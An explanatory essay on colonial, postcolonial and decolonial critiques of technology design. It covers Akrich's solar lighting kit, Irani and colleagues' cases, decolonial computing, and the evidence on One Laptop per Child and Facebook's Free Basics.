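# Colonial and postcolonial critiques of computing: whom technology is designed for and who is left out

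## What do "colonial", "postcolonial" and "decolonial" mean when said of computing?

Postcolonial computing is an approach to studying technology design. Researchers who take this approach treat every design as the work of particular people in a particular place, who usually have more power than the people who will use it. They count colonial history among the causes of that inequality. Five researchers at American universities named the approach in 2010, in a paper about design for poorer countries. Other scholars have since applied related ideas to data, machine learning and the language models behind chatbots, under names such as "decolonial computing" and "data colonialism".

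*Postcolonial Computing* (Irani, Vertesi and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a lightbulb that travelled from Europe to Africa as a single sealed unit. Its designers had sealed it so that users could not damage it, but this also made it impossible to adapt, which users needed to do where the power source was far from the room that needed light.

This condenses fieldwork by the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich, and the original is more instructive. *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (Akrich, 1987) examines a whole solar lighting kit, with a panel, a storage battery and fluorescent tubes. The French government's energy agency, AFME, wanted to meet what its informants had described as a crucial need in developing countries, and to help French makers of solar cells build a market. The wires between the parts had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, so installers struggled to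 fit the kit to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capitals stocked neither the tubes nor the watertight batteries. Akrich's later English version, which Irani and colleagues cite, adds that the contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician and said he would visit twice a year himself. The only switch was on the lamp, normally out of reach.

The designers had reasons for these choices. They limited the length of the wires because long wires waste power. Direct current was cheaper to supply, but local electricians had trained on alternating current and might have connected the poles the wrong way round. The unusual plugs and sealed batteries kept people from interfering with the kit and breaking it. The designers wanted a kit that would work whatever anyone did to it, for the sake of their client. That client was the agency and, behind it, the governments that would receive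 the kits as gifts, rather than the people who would use the lamps. Akrich uses the word "script" for the assumptions about users and surroundings that designers build into an object. In the lighting kit's script, the user was docile, and the electricians and shopkeepers who normally keep equipment running had no role.

The case is odd because the kit's makers had developed it specifically for poorer countries. Akrich compares it with the small fuel-burning generators that youth groups in rural Senegal used, lent and rented out. Manufacturers had designed those generators for other people and climates, yet owners, renters and porters had developed a working arrangement around them. So neither good intentions toward a place nor foreign origin determines whether a technology fits there. That depends on whose circumstances the designers assumed: whose rooms and repair shops or, for a computer,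 whose language and schooling.

Akrich explains the kit by who commissioned it and who paid for it, without needing colonial history. Designers misjudge users everywhere. Writers who use the word "colonial" make a further claim about why designers so regularly misjudge the same peoples.

### Colonialism and coloniality

Colonialism is rule over a people and their land by an outside power that takes land, labour and resources. Most colonialism in this sense has ended. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, an essay written in Spanish around 1990, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) agrees that European colonialism seems to be over as a formal political system, but argues that the ordering of peoples it produced remains. He uses "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power, knowledge and ranking that outlast formal rule.

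Quijano's account starts with the conquest of the Americas. The conquerors ranked people by race and believed the ranking was a biological fact. They then used it to decide who would earn wages, who would farm or trade independently, and who would be a serf or a slave. Quijano argues that the ranking survived independence, which came first in the Americas and then, after the Second World War, in Asia and Africa. His evidence is that the great majority of the world's exploited people today belong to the "races" and "nations" into which colonisers had sorted the colonised. That is a very broad correlation, and he gives no figures for it. He also acknowledges that coloniality does not explain every form of exploitation.

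The essay's discussion of knowledge bears most directly on computing. Quijano argues that colonisers suppressed local ways of knowing and recording while taking the local knowledge they found useful, above all in mining, agriculture and engineering. Later they taught European methods selectively to some of the colonised, and European culture became attractive because it offered a way to power. The lasting effect was a one-way relation in which Europeans were the ones who produced knowledge and treated everyone else as objects of study. Quijano gives the example of African art, which inspired Western artists but was classed as "exotic" and denied equal rank in the European-dominated order.

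In later writing Quijano named four areas of life that people fight to control. María Lugones, an Argentine philosopher who built on his work, quotes the list as "sex, labor, collective authority and subjectivity/intersubjectivity, their resources and products". In plainer words, with a question that each one raises about computing:

- Labour is the matter of who works for whom and who keeps the product. Who labels the data, and at what wage?
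- Collective authority is government in the widest sense. Who sets the rules for a system that people in forty countries use?
- Sex covers sexuality, reproduction and the relations between men and women. Whose phone is it, in a household with one phone?
- Subjectivity and intersubjectivity cover how people understand themselves and one another, which includes what they accept as knowledge. Whose account of a place does a search engine or a chatbot repeat?

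Lugones examined how race and gender intersect in this scheme, and argued that colonisers had imposed their own gender order along with their racial one.

### Postcolonial and decolonial

In ordinary usage, "postcolonial" means "after independence". In scholarship, "postcolonial" and "decolonial" are the names of two traditions that began in different places.

Postcolonial studies came out of the humanities. The sociologist Gurminder Bhambra, in *Postcolonial and decolonial dialogues* (2014), traces the field to the ideas of Edward Said, Homi Bhabha and Gayatri Spivak. In *Orientalism* (1978), the best-known work in the field, Said argued that European writers and scholars assembled a single picture of "the East" as backward and irrational, and that this picture helped Europeans to rule it. The emphasis has stayed on culture: who describes whom, in what terms, and with what authority. Bhambra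 also sees this tendency, though she notes that much postcolonial work deals with economic matters too.

Decolonial thought began in Latin America, at first mainly in the social sciences. Its leading figures are Quijano, Lugones and the semiotician Walter Mignolo. They start their history with the conquest of the Americas, some three centuries before the British and French empires that Said studied. They also make the stronger claim that modern science, the modern state and the world market developed together with colonial rule, so nobody can remove the colonial parts of modernity and leave the rest as it is. Several decolonial writers therefore call for "delinking", which means no longer treating European standards of knowledge as universal.

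Scholars disagree about how deep the difference between postcolonial and decolonial thought goes. Bhambra, in a later text for the journal Cerebration, judged that the questions the two fields share outweigh what separates them. Some decolonial writers think their work has overtaken postcolonial theory. Colpani, Mascat and Smiet (2022), in *Postcolonial Responses to Decolonial Interventions*, reject that view and want postcolonial scholars to respond.

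The same difference in emphasis appears in computing. Irani and colleagues use the milder word, "postcolonial", very broadly. They use "postcolonial condition" to mean life in a world shaped by colonial history, and they include Sweden and China as much as India or Kenya. They propose changing how designers see all design, including design for people like themselves. Writers who choose "decolonial" tend to question computing itself, as a product of the colonial world order.

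Most of these critiques also use the term "Global South" for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The label is more political than geographical, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, but not Australia, which is south of it. It is convenient but rather imprecise. It puts countries as different as Brazil and Bangladesh in one category, and it leaves out people such as Aboriginal Australians, who live with the consequences of colonisation inside a rich country.

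### The fields and machines in question

Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the study of how people use computers and how to design usable ones. Its usual method is user-centred. Designers observe prospective users, turn their observations into a list of requirements, build something and test it on users.

HCI4D is the branch of HCI concerned with economic development (the "4D" stands for "for development"). Its researchers design technology for people in poorer countries, such as software for keeping records of small loans in villages. Irani and colleagues consider the Appropriate Technology movement of the 1970s and 1980s a forerunner of HCI4D. The movement's advocates expected more from small machines that suited local skills and materials than from large engineering schemes.

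A large language model, or LLM, is a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Developers make one in roughly three stages.

1. They collect text, mostly from the web, with books and computer code added. Filters remove duplicates and whatever the developers regard as junk. Software then cuts the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The result is the training data.
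2. They train the model on it. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next would have scored a little higher. Many billions of such adjustments leave a system that can continue almost any kind of text that was common in the collection. Languages and subjects that were rare there have had far less influence on it.
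3. They bring in human judgement. Paid workers write sample answers, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developers train the model further toward the kind of answer the workers preferred. To save labour, developers commonly train a second model to predict the workers' ratings, or have an AI model grade answers against written guidelines. People still choose the guidelines and the raters.

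### A short lineage

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, trace the first link between computing and colonialism to the 2010 paper on postcolonial computing, though the critique of communications technology as an instrument of empire is much older. They take part in the work they survey, and they acknowledge that their own position shapes their account.

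- 1969: Herbert Schiller, in *Mass Communications and American Empire*, warns that poorer countries which must import communications equipment and content fall under the sway of the powers that supply them.
- 2010: Irani and colleagues bring postcolonial studies into HCI.
- 2012: Paul Dourish, one of the authors of the 2010 paper, and Scott Mainwaring criticise a "colonial impulse" in ubiquitous computing, the programme of building computers into everyday surroundings.
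- 2016: Syed Mustafa Ali sets out decolonial computing, in which computing itself is a modern and therefore a colonial phenomenon.
- 2016: Jim Thatcher and colleagues propose "data colonialism" as a metaphor for what companies do when they gather personal data.
- 2019: Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias drop the metaphor and describe the taking of data as a new stage of colonialism.
- 2019: Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" for the hold of American technology companies on the Global South, southern Africa in particular.
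- 2019: Paola Ricaurte analyses data practices as a continuation of violence against the knowledge of women, indigenous peoples and ethnic groups.
- 2019: Mirca Madianou coins "technocolonialism" for the use of data systems in humanitarian aid.
- 2020: Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac write of "algorithmic coloniality", the reproduction of colonial power structures in algorithms.

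Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, shows that digital rights activists from the Global South had been developing and popularising these ideas over the previous decade, so a list of academic papers gives a lopsided picture of where the ideas came from. He thinks the activists' work, together with the older precedents, helps to explain why scholars in unconnected disciplines adopted such similar terms at about the same time. The vocabulary has since spread well beyond academic journals. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* calls it almost unavoidable in writing about AI and the internet, and points to recent books such as Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025).

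Different writers use "colonial" to mean different things. Thatcher and colleagues use it as a comparison, in which companies take data somewhat as empires took land. Kwet uses it to say that today's companies carry on economic relations that empire set up. Couldry and Mejias use it for a new seizure, this time of human life, which they say affects people in London or Ohio as well as in Nairobi. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) propose keeping "digital colonialism" for the claim of continuity with historical colonialism and using "data extractivism" where a writer intends only the metaphor.

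## What does postcolonial computing say about how design works?

Irani and colleagues apply their approach to design methods as well as to the products of design. They argue that the methods, like the products, come from particular places and favour particular people, although the methods look neutral. They support this argument with four cases drawn from their own fieldwork and from histories of technology.

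### Four cases

A multinational company was developing a network of sensors to help elderly people keep living at home, and wanted to know whether it could sell the product in Brazil, Russia, India and China. Money for travel was short, so the company sent one of the authors, then a summer intern, to immigrant families in and around a mid-sized American town. The intern was supposed to find examples of each national culture and learn about its attitudes to health and ageing. But the families called themselves "American" in some situations and "foreign" in others, and their daily lives connected the town to people abroad.

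The paper uses this case to distinguish two views of culture, which it calls taxonomic and generative. In the taxonomic view, a culture is a fixed set of traits belonging to a nation or region, so a designer can look up what its members are like. The best-known source for designers who take this view is Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who scored whole countries on a few dimensions such as individualism. In the generative view, people keep making culture as they deal with one another, and one person takes part in several cultures at once, including those of a profession, a class and a family.

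The generative view has practical advantages. Designers can learn little about a particular person from a national average, and a snapshot of traits does not help them predict the changes they are usually trying to bring about. Software that makes village lending more efficient, for instance, can also shift power between neighbours or between husband and wife. The authors do not deny that people in one country may see things in similar ways, but they think this similarity has to be explained and cannot be used as an explanation. DeWitt Prat (2024) took a comparable approach to language models in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, treating language as fluid and multicultural.

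The water filter project is the strongest of the four cases. An American health charity, called HealthWorks in the paper, wanted to reduce water-borne illness by creating a commercial market for household water filters among poor Indians. It hired an Indian design firm to test prototypes in people's homes. The ideal participant was "fairly poor", drank dirty river water, was often ill from it and had no filter. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres from village to village and found few such people. Most villagers seemed content with their water or even proud of it. Many complained of health problems from excess fluoride in the well water, which the prototypes could not remove. "Where is the poverty?!" one designer cried at a team meeting. The team eventually loosened its criteria and recruited people who were curious about the filter.

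HealthWorks chose not to pursue the fluoride problem. It adapted technologies from rich countries for use in poor ones, and cheap filters against bacteria already existed. A fluoride filter would have needed longer research for a problem that seemed less universal. Local activists were demanding a public solution through politics and infrastructure. The paper describes the project as a solution in search of users and connects it to the anthropologist James Ferguson's argument that development agencies turn political problems into technical ones. In his example from Lesotho, the World Bank recommended agricultural technology to farmers who had lost their arable land to Dutch settlers.

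The case shows a charity that kept testing a product for one health problem while repeatedly hearing about another. It does not prove that the filters were useless, since the account rests on what villagers told a design team, and people can be proud of water that makes them ill.

The third case concerns designers in Brazil, where the government gave incentives during the 1970s and 1980s to companies that designed and made computers in the country. One of them, Unitron, reverse-engineered Apple's Macintosh and built a compatible machine, nicknamed "Mac de periferia" (Mac of the periphery). Apple had no intellectual property protection for the Macintosh in Brazil, but it put enough economic pressure on the government and Brazilian businesses that people there came to see Unitron's work as piracy instead of a national achievement. Irani and colleagues conclude that economic power helps decide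 what counts as legitimate design.

A reader who thinks Unitron copied too much can still accept that conclusion, because the case is about who had the power to settle the matter. The pressure doesn't always come from a foreign company. Prieto-Ñañez, in *Postcolonial Histories of Computing* (2016), describes a prototype for a "national" personal computer in Colombia in 1984. Businesses that traded in electronic parts developed it, but scepticism from computer engineers trained in the United States doomed it.

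The last case is about who may tell a story, and where. In February 2009 a Skype call linked ten researchers and collaborators in California, Darwin, Melbourne and the homelands of the Yolngu, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia. They were working on a project in which Yolngu authorities would teach university classes from their own lands. A researcher suggested that D, another member of the group, talk with her brother on camera about a story called the Turtle dreaming. D was reluctant because Yolngu brothers and sisters observe rules of avoidance, and because she was on land belonging to her classificatory grandmother's people, where she had no authority to tell that story. She could have told it at her home settlement, but the mobile connection there was poor and the satellite phone had a delay.

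A better connection would have removed only one of these obstacles. The others arose because, for the Yolngu, knowledge belongs to particular people and places. Design methods generally assume that researchers can collect knowledge from users, write it down and hand it to engineers. The paper warns against treating this as a simple contrast between indigenous and scientific knowledge, since in any setting a person needs the authority to speak and an audience that recognises it.

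### Engagement, articulation and translation

Irani and colleagues divide design into engagement, articulation and translation to reveal decisions that the usual user-centred steps hide. They do not apply all three to the water filter case, but it shows how people can be left out at each stage.

Engagement is how designers get to know the people and the activity they are designing for, and every form of it depends on some prior relationship. Participatory design, in which future users help to plan a system, developed mainly in Scandinavia, where unions already had a strong role in workplace decisions. Researchers have had trouble reproducing it elsewhere. In India, the client had decided who would be a suitable participant before the team met any villagers. People whose water problem was fluoride could talk to the designers, but they did not fit the client's description.

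Articulation is the work of turning what designers have seen and heard into needs and requirements, and it matters whose needs they choose. Critics of One Laptop per Child, a programme to give cheap laptops to children in poorer countries, have suggested that a family or community might have been a better owner than a child. For the filters, the need was protection from bacteria, and it was defined as the need of a household that would buy the product. The fluoride complaint never became a requirement. The activists' demand could hardly have become one, because a specification for a household appliance cannot include a public water system.

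Translation turns requirements into statements about technology and finally into a thing. The word is meant in two senses, changing a text into another language and, in geometry, moving a figure from place to place. The point in both is that somebody chooses what to carry across. HealthWorks turned "safe water" into a filter that small rural and slum businesses would sell. That leaves out households that cannot afford one and does nothing for anyone whose well contains too much fluoride. A usability test at this point might find that the filter was easy to use, but it would not bring back the people and problems that had dropped out earlier.

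### Language as more than an interface

*Postcolonial language and culture theory for HCI4D* (Merritt and Bardzell, 2011) applied the ideas of the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o to the design of technology for international development. Ngũgĩ held that a language carries a culture as well as messages. Through it, people learn who they are and how they relate to others, so a power that imposes its own language can damage their confidence in themselves. Merritt and Bardzell extended this argument to the menus, icons and spoken prompts of computer systems.

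Merritt and Bardzell used the example of MOSES, a public video kiosk that Western developers had designed to help reconciliation in Liberia after its civil wars. In a trial with a paper mock-up and spoken instructions, users almost always pressed whichever button the voice announced first. The instructions took the form "if you want this, press that", but users seemed to hear a command. Merritt and Bardzell argued that designers can add to a sense of inferiority when they record such responses as users' errors.

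The trial does not show whether culture caused the mistake. People who have never used a voice menu may make the same mistake in any country, and button presses cannot show whether anyone felt inferior. Even without knowing the cause, the designers could change the instructions instead of blaming the users.

Bidwell (2016), in *Moving the centre to design social media in rural Africa*, thinks Merritt and Bardzell took too little from Ngũgĩ. They concentrated on visual signs and the meanings of words, while he also cared about speech and performance. When he learned that people in Nairobi cafes were reading aloud his first book in Gikuyu, his home language, he began to write novels for performance. Bidwell argues that designers trained in a writing culture tend to see people who rely on speech as lacking literacy, and to miss their skills.

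Bidwell applied the three-part account of engagement, articulation and translation to a project of her own. She had worked with people in a low-income rural community in South Africa on a system for recording, storing and sharing voice files on a portable display that the community owned together. The inhabitants did not use it as the designers had predicted. Bidwell concluded that the designers had treated speech rather like a document, as something separable from the speaker and from the rhythm of the day. Applying the account to her own work was more demanding than criticising somebody else's failure, but she did so in hindsight, and her analysis cannot show that a design based on oral practice would have done better.

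### Five tactics

In *A Tactical Survey* (2012), Philip, Irani and Dourish, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, offer five "tactics", meaning small, improvised responses to unequal power rather than a general plan. Each draws attention to something that people who study or build technology tend to overlook.

- Trace what had to be in place for an object to exist. Next to a photograph of two girls using a One Laptop per Child machine, the authors put one from the factory where women assembled them.
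- Look for the work that a system of rules excludes. Unitron's engineers had to work out how to make the machine reliably with local skills and parts, yet the charge of piracy left no room for calling this innovation.
- Distrust claims that two cultures differ by nature, and examine how technology and institutions help to make the difference. This applies to flattering claims too, such as the idea that *jugaad*, the Indian art of improvised repair, is in the genes.
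- Where knowledge seems to flow from rich places to poor ones, look for movement the other way. The Warumungu people of Australia helped to build a digital archive that grants access by kinship, which upsets the usual choice between public and private.
- Begin with particulars instead of adding them later to a universal model. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for pennies, human labour is part of the computing from the start.

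One example of the tactic about cultural difference concerns Erin, a business analyst at a large American internet company. Her colleagues in India had to find customers likely to pay for a better service, but the websites and brands of the businesses they proposed did not appeal to the Americans. As headquarters staff, the Americans made the final decision on what counted as a good prospect, but they could not explain their standard. So they gave the Indian team formal calculations instead, and Erin concluded that her Indian colleagues were strong at maths but weaker in "gut judgment".

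By then the company had arranged the work so that the Indian employees could show the first ability but had little chance to show the second, which made her stereotype look like a conclusion drawn from experience. This is one manager's account, and perhaps the suggested customers really were poor prospects. Even so, it offers a mechanism by which a division of labour can produce a supposed cultural trait, which the 2010 paper's argument about culture had mostly left abstract.

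### Who computes, where and for whom?

Ali (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, finds postcolonial computing too mild. He asks how the meaning of computing depends on who does it and where, including their race and their country's position in a world economy that colonial powers built. He wants practitioners to build with and for people at the edges of that economy, starting from those people's own knowledge.

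His argument that computing is colonial rests on the decolonial claim that modernity is inseparable from colonial rule. If that is right, computing is colonial "through and through" because it is a product of modernity, rather than just having a colonial impulse in some of its branches.

This argument covers too much. By the same reasoning, vaccination and trade unions are colonial. Ali might well accept that, but a description that fits every modern system equally cannot help a designer tell harmful systems from harmless ones. His questions about who and where are more useful for that purpose than his conclusion.

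Ali's criticisms expose issues that the earlier papers handled lightly. Dourish had written about "embodied" computing, in which people interact with machines through touch, gesture and wearable devices. Ali objects that the body in such theories has no race, and that the theorists, who are mostly white, male and Western, present a body rather like their own as universal. He also faults postcolonial computing for its silence about reparations, and he calls postcolonial theory "a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism" because it relies on French philosophers such as Foucault and Derrida.

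Ali overstates his case when he writes that the proponents of postcolonial computing are silent on race. Philip and colleagues discuss stereotypes of Asians and advertising images of children of colour, although, unlike Ali, they do not treat race as the principle that organises the whole system. His complaint that postcolonial theory neglects economics also doesn't fit Irani and colleagues well, given the Unitron and water filter examples. He is right about reparations, since neither paper discusses what anyone owes to the people whom past technologies harmed.

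In the later *Decolonising Computing* (2023), slides for a talk on British universities, Ali applies the same questions to his own side, asking who is carrying out the decolonising, where and why.

### Evidence and method

Four cases and five short vignettes can show that something happens and suggest how, but not how often. Irani and colleagues say they chose their cases from the "revealing fringes" of design, which is a good place to find hidden assumptions but a poor one for estimating how common they are. The papers also do not compare projects whose designers thought about power with projects whose designers did not, so they cannot show whether a postcolonial approach leads to better products.

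"Postcolonial Computing" states that its aim is to understand how all design is culturally located and full of power, rather than to design better for "other" cultures. By that standard, whether its advice works is the wrong test of the paper. This also makes its position hard to refute, because successful and failed products are equally culturally located.

Some of the claims can be tested by counting, however. If people treat Western design as the general case, researchers' writing should reflect that. *Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI* (Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by Kou and colleagues of 306 papers published between 2013 and 2016 at CHI, the field's leading conference. Authors who had studied people outside the West had to be specific and detailed about the setting, and they titled their papers differently from authors who had studied Westerners.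 These findings fit the claim, but they concern publication habits and don't show whether the resulting technology served anyone worse.

Designers have a more immediate objection, that postcolonial computing leaves them without a method. Philip and colleagues concede that designers would be justified in asking for a road map, but they describe postcolonial computing as "more mode than method", a way of asking questions. A fixed procedure applied everywhere would repeat the mistake they describe. Their answer is consistent with their critique, but it is not much use to a designer who has to choose participants soon.

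Other work has tried to be more practical. *Toward an Afro-Centric Indigenous HCI Paradigm* (Winschiers-Theophilus and Bidwell, 2013) describes working with a rural community in Namibia on a digital representation of its knowledge. The project started from *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. In practice, the designers treated themselves as part of a wider community rather than as detached observers, and kept renegotiating their relations with the residents. The approach gives designers a way to work, but if they assume that "African" communities think collectively, they come close to the fixed view of culture that the 2010 paper rejected.

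Hedemyr's *Why Does "Participatory" Make Me Shiver* (2017) lists questions to ask throughout a project, including who is funding it and what they want, who in the room is being paid, and whether a participant can decline to continue. Hedemyr, a Swedish artist and choreographer, once spent a day a week for a year working with employees at an insulation factory, which was supposed to be an opportunity for her. She earned 5,500 euros, while the managers valued the resulting press coverage at 150,000 euros or more. The joint artwork she had hoped for was never made.

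She complains that Irani and colleagues write mainly about Western designers working in poorer countries, and she wants to use postcolonial ideas within Sweden as well. Her questions are good, and a designer could use them right away, but hardly any of them depend on colonial history. A union representative might ask the same questions, and calling a case like the factory's "colonial" seems to add little to calling it "unequal".

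### Three paradoxes for researchers outside the West

Lazem and colleagues examine what happens when the people taking up these ideas are themselves African or Arab. Most of them are, and they belong to AfriCHI and ArabHCI, two research communities formed so that Africans and Arabs could represent themselves in the field. They combined their own experience with a small survey, answered by 17 of the 45 people they approached in AfriCHI and three of the six in ArabHCI. The replies are enough to illustrate a dilemma, but too few to show how many researchers feel it.

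The terminology paradox concerns the word "decolonisation". Western scholars produced most of the literature that uses it. Local researchers who use the word may seem to accuse Western colleagues of colonising, but if they avoid it, they may have to describe local concerns in borrowed terms such as "technology for development". Because of a mistake in the survey, some people answered questions about both "decolonisation" and "local knowledge". Lazem and colleagues had intended the terms as near equivalents, but the answers differed. One respondent opposed imposing a decolonisation lens on all research in Africa but wanted action in support of local knowledge. Lazem and colleagues argue that researchers should use the word openly and define it for their own circumstances. They also wonder whether a better term might come from the researchers it is supposed to help.

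The ethical paradox is that researchers often pursue decolonisation with Western money and methods, and need Western reviewers to approve the results. Two of the paper's authors had worked on an internationally funded project to design mobile apps that would preserve the songs, poems and oral traditions of Egyptian Bedouins. The project was meant to put local designers in the lead, but when the team asked these designers who held power, they said the funders or the academics held the most and gained the most. The paper does not reject Western knowledge, which several respondents called complementary to their own. It recommends that teams discuss power openly and that local institutions review the terms of collaboration. These steps are sensible, but the money would still come from the same funders.

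The micro-colonisation paradox arises among local researchers and designers. Some local researchers regard colonialism as history and prefer to work within a global science. "I am doing research on AI which is the same everywhere", one respondent wrote. Lazem and colleagues argue that such researchers can bring unsuitable methods into their own countries without noticing, and that local designers can look down on a community much as foreigners might. They report a lack of empathy and a disregard for cultural particulars among local designers working with people culturally distant from them. They propose scrutinising relations between local people in the same way as relations between North and South.

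That reply complicates the question of who designs and where. Every community has powerful and marginal members, and a project that defers to "local tradition" may be following the views of the men who speak for it. Designers hired from the country in question may notice things that a visitor would miss, but they won't necessarily listen to a poor woman from another region.

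## Why did technologies designed abroad misfit, and why did designers not hear of it?

The water filter project involved one design team and a few villages. One Laptop per Child distributed about 2.5 million laptops, and economists tested it in a randomised trial, so there is much better evidence of what happened when its designers misjudged their users. Facebook's free internet service and its handling of posts in Burmese are less well measured but involved far more people.

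### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced the project in 2005. The theory behind it came from Seymour Papert, an MIT professor who had argued since the 1960s that children with free access to computers would explore mathematics playfully and largely by themselves. Each child aged 6 to 12 would own a small, tough laptop called the XO, which would cost $100 and come with free software, including programming tools. Negroponte talked of "helicopter deployments" to remote areas.

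Several advertised features never worked. Morgan Ames recounts in *Charismatic Technology* (2015) that the hand crank for charging the battery never reached a working prototype. The laptops could connect directly to one another, but they slowed to a stop when more than a few were connected, and later software dropped the feature. The laptop's lowest price was $188.

Ames, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *The Charisma Machine* (Ames, 2019) that so few children took to the laptop because its developers designed it for "technically precocious boys", idealised versions of their younger selves. The developers remembered teaching themselves to program, but she says in CITRIS's *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy* that they rarely mentioned who had bought them the computer or answered their questions. Such memories are a poor guide to how much repair, electricity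 and adult help a laptop needs.

Her main evidence is a seven-month study of a project in Paraguay, with fieldwork in 2010 and a return visit in 2013. Paraguay was a favourable case. Enthusiasts held it up as a success, and Paraguay Educa, the local organisation running the project, not only handed out 10,000 laptops but also installed sockets and wireless internet in schools, trained teachers and provided technical support. Even so, about two-thirds of the pupils hardly used their laptops. Fifteen per cent of all pupils had one that was too badly broken, and about half were uninterested or found the machine too frustrating. The remaining third used theirs mainly for games, music and videos, for which the hardware was badly suited. Most teachers gave up on using the laptops in lessons because, in any given lesson, many pupils had forgotten to bring or charge theirs or had deleted the software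 they needed.

More laptops broke than anyone had expected. The project supplied one per cent extra as spares, but a little over a year after the handout 15 per cent did not work, and at least as many again had missing keys, dead pixels or other faults, according to Henry Jenkins' *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019). The project's leaders had expected children to do the repairs, and Papert thought an eight-year-old could handle 90 per cent of technical support. By 2013 one participant's generous estimate was that 40 per cent of the laptops were usable.

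Ames's findings also suggest that the misfit was not simply cultural. The Paraguayan pupils who used their laptops did much the same things with them as children she knew in the United States. She pointed out to Henry Jenkins that most of the developers' own classmates had not cared about computers either. So the developers misjudged most children, including American ones. But Paraguayan schools were less able to cope with the mistake. Some had no working toilets. Negroponte urged governments to pay for the laptops out of their textbook budgets, but Ames found only one Paraguayan school that consistently used textbooks, and an evangelical church in Texas sponsored that school.

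Peru bought about 900,000 laptops, more than any other country, and researchers chose at random which of a group of schools would get them first. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) compared 209 poor rural primary schools selected for laptops with 110 that were not, after about 15 months. The selected schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82 per cent of pupils in the selected schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26 per cent in the others, and 42 per cent had used one at home, compared with 4 per cent.

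The children had used the laptops but had not learned more mathematics or language. The estimated gain was practically zero, at 0.003 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread), and the sample was large enough to rule out a gain above 0.11. Pupils with laptops scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed, which the researchers equated with about five months of normal development. However, the statistical evidence for this difference was weak, and Cristia and colleagues call the result inconclusive in their journal version (2017).

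*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools and their pupils over ten years to test whether schools had simply needed more time to learn how to use the machines. It found no significant effect on test results, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the results rule out gains in second-grade scores of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. The share of pupils moving up to the next grade fell by one percentage point, though this result was only just significant at the 10 per cent level after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The early gain in reasoning did not reappear. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils became clearly better at using XO laptops,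 but only slightly better at using desktop computers and no better at using the internet.

The comparison was imperfect because the government also gave some laptops to the comparison schools from 2011, and by 2019 those schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil. But the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

The trial is strong evidence that handing out laptops in this way did not improve schooling, but it cannot establish a colonial cause. A sceptic could reasonably blame ordinary bad education policy. About 70 per cent of teachers in the laptop schools attended a 40-hour course, but a 2013 survey found that the programme had not improved teachers' digital skills. Hardly any of the schools had internet access. The laptops had little software that matched the mathematics and language lessons, and some head teachers kept them at school because the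 government would not replace damaged ones. Cristia and colleagues also note that earlier programmes to put computers in schools, including ones in Israel and the Netherlands, had typically failed to raise test scores.

Colonial history may still explain part of the background. Ames told CITRIS that in many cases the infrastructure gaps the project ignored reflect centuries of colonialism and exploitation. She also objects to how the project's leaders described children, ahead of parents, schools or governments, as the people who would change their societies. She called this a "sneakier form of cultural imperialism" because it meant steering children away from the culture they were born into. That seems a fair reading of what the leaders said, but it fits what happened less well, because almost none of the children she observed cared about the leaders' vision.

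The early results from Peru also leave out the pupils whom the laptops may have suited least. For logistical reasons, the researchers dropped 70 schools that did not teach in Spanish.

### Free Basics

Free Basics gave mobile phone users access to a few stripped-down websites without charging them for data, a practice known as zero-rating. Facebook launched it in Zambia in July 2014 as Internet.org, with 13 services that included Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a maternal health site and a job portal. According to *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020), Facebook assumed that people stayed offline because data was expensive and because they did not yet know what the internet was good for. It expected that people who tried the free sites would want to pay for the rest of the internet, and that phone companies would then recover the cost of carrying the free traffic.

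Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, presented the project as philanthropy and suggested that it might never make a profit. Nothias is sceptical, with good reason. In 2010 Facebook launched a free text-only version of its site with 50 phone companies in 45 countries, and described that service as business.

India was the largest potential market, with a billion people offline in 2013. The activist group Save the Internet objected that Facebook was deciding which websites poor people could see. The group said this violated net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Facebook opened the service to any website that met its technical requirements, renamed it Free Basics and advertised it heavily. It also prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a prewritten email supporting the service.

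In February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* banned phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on its content. The rule covered every company's schemes, including Facebook's, with an exception for emergencies. The regulator conceded that free websites might bring people online sooner, but it was more worried about letting companies choose the sites, since most Indians were not yet online and a company's selection would shape what they knew. It also doubted that free access would lead people to pay for data later, because those who could not afford data before would not necessarily be able to afford it afterwards.

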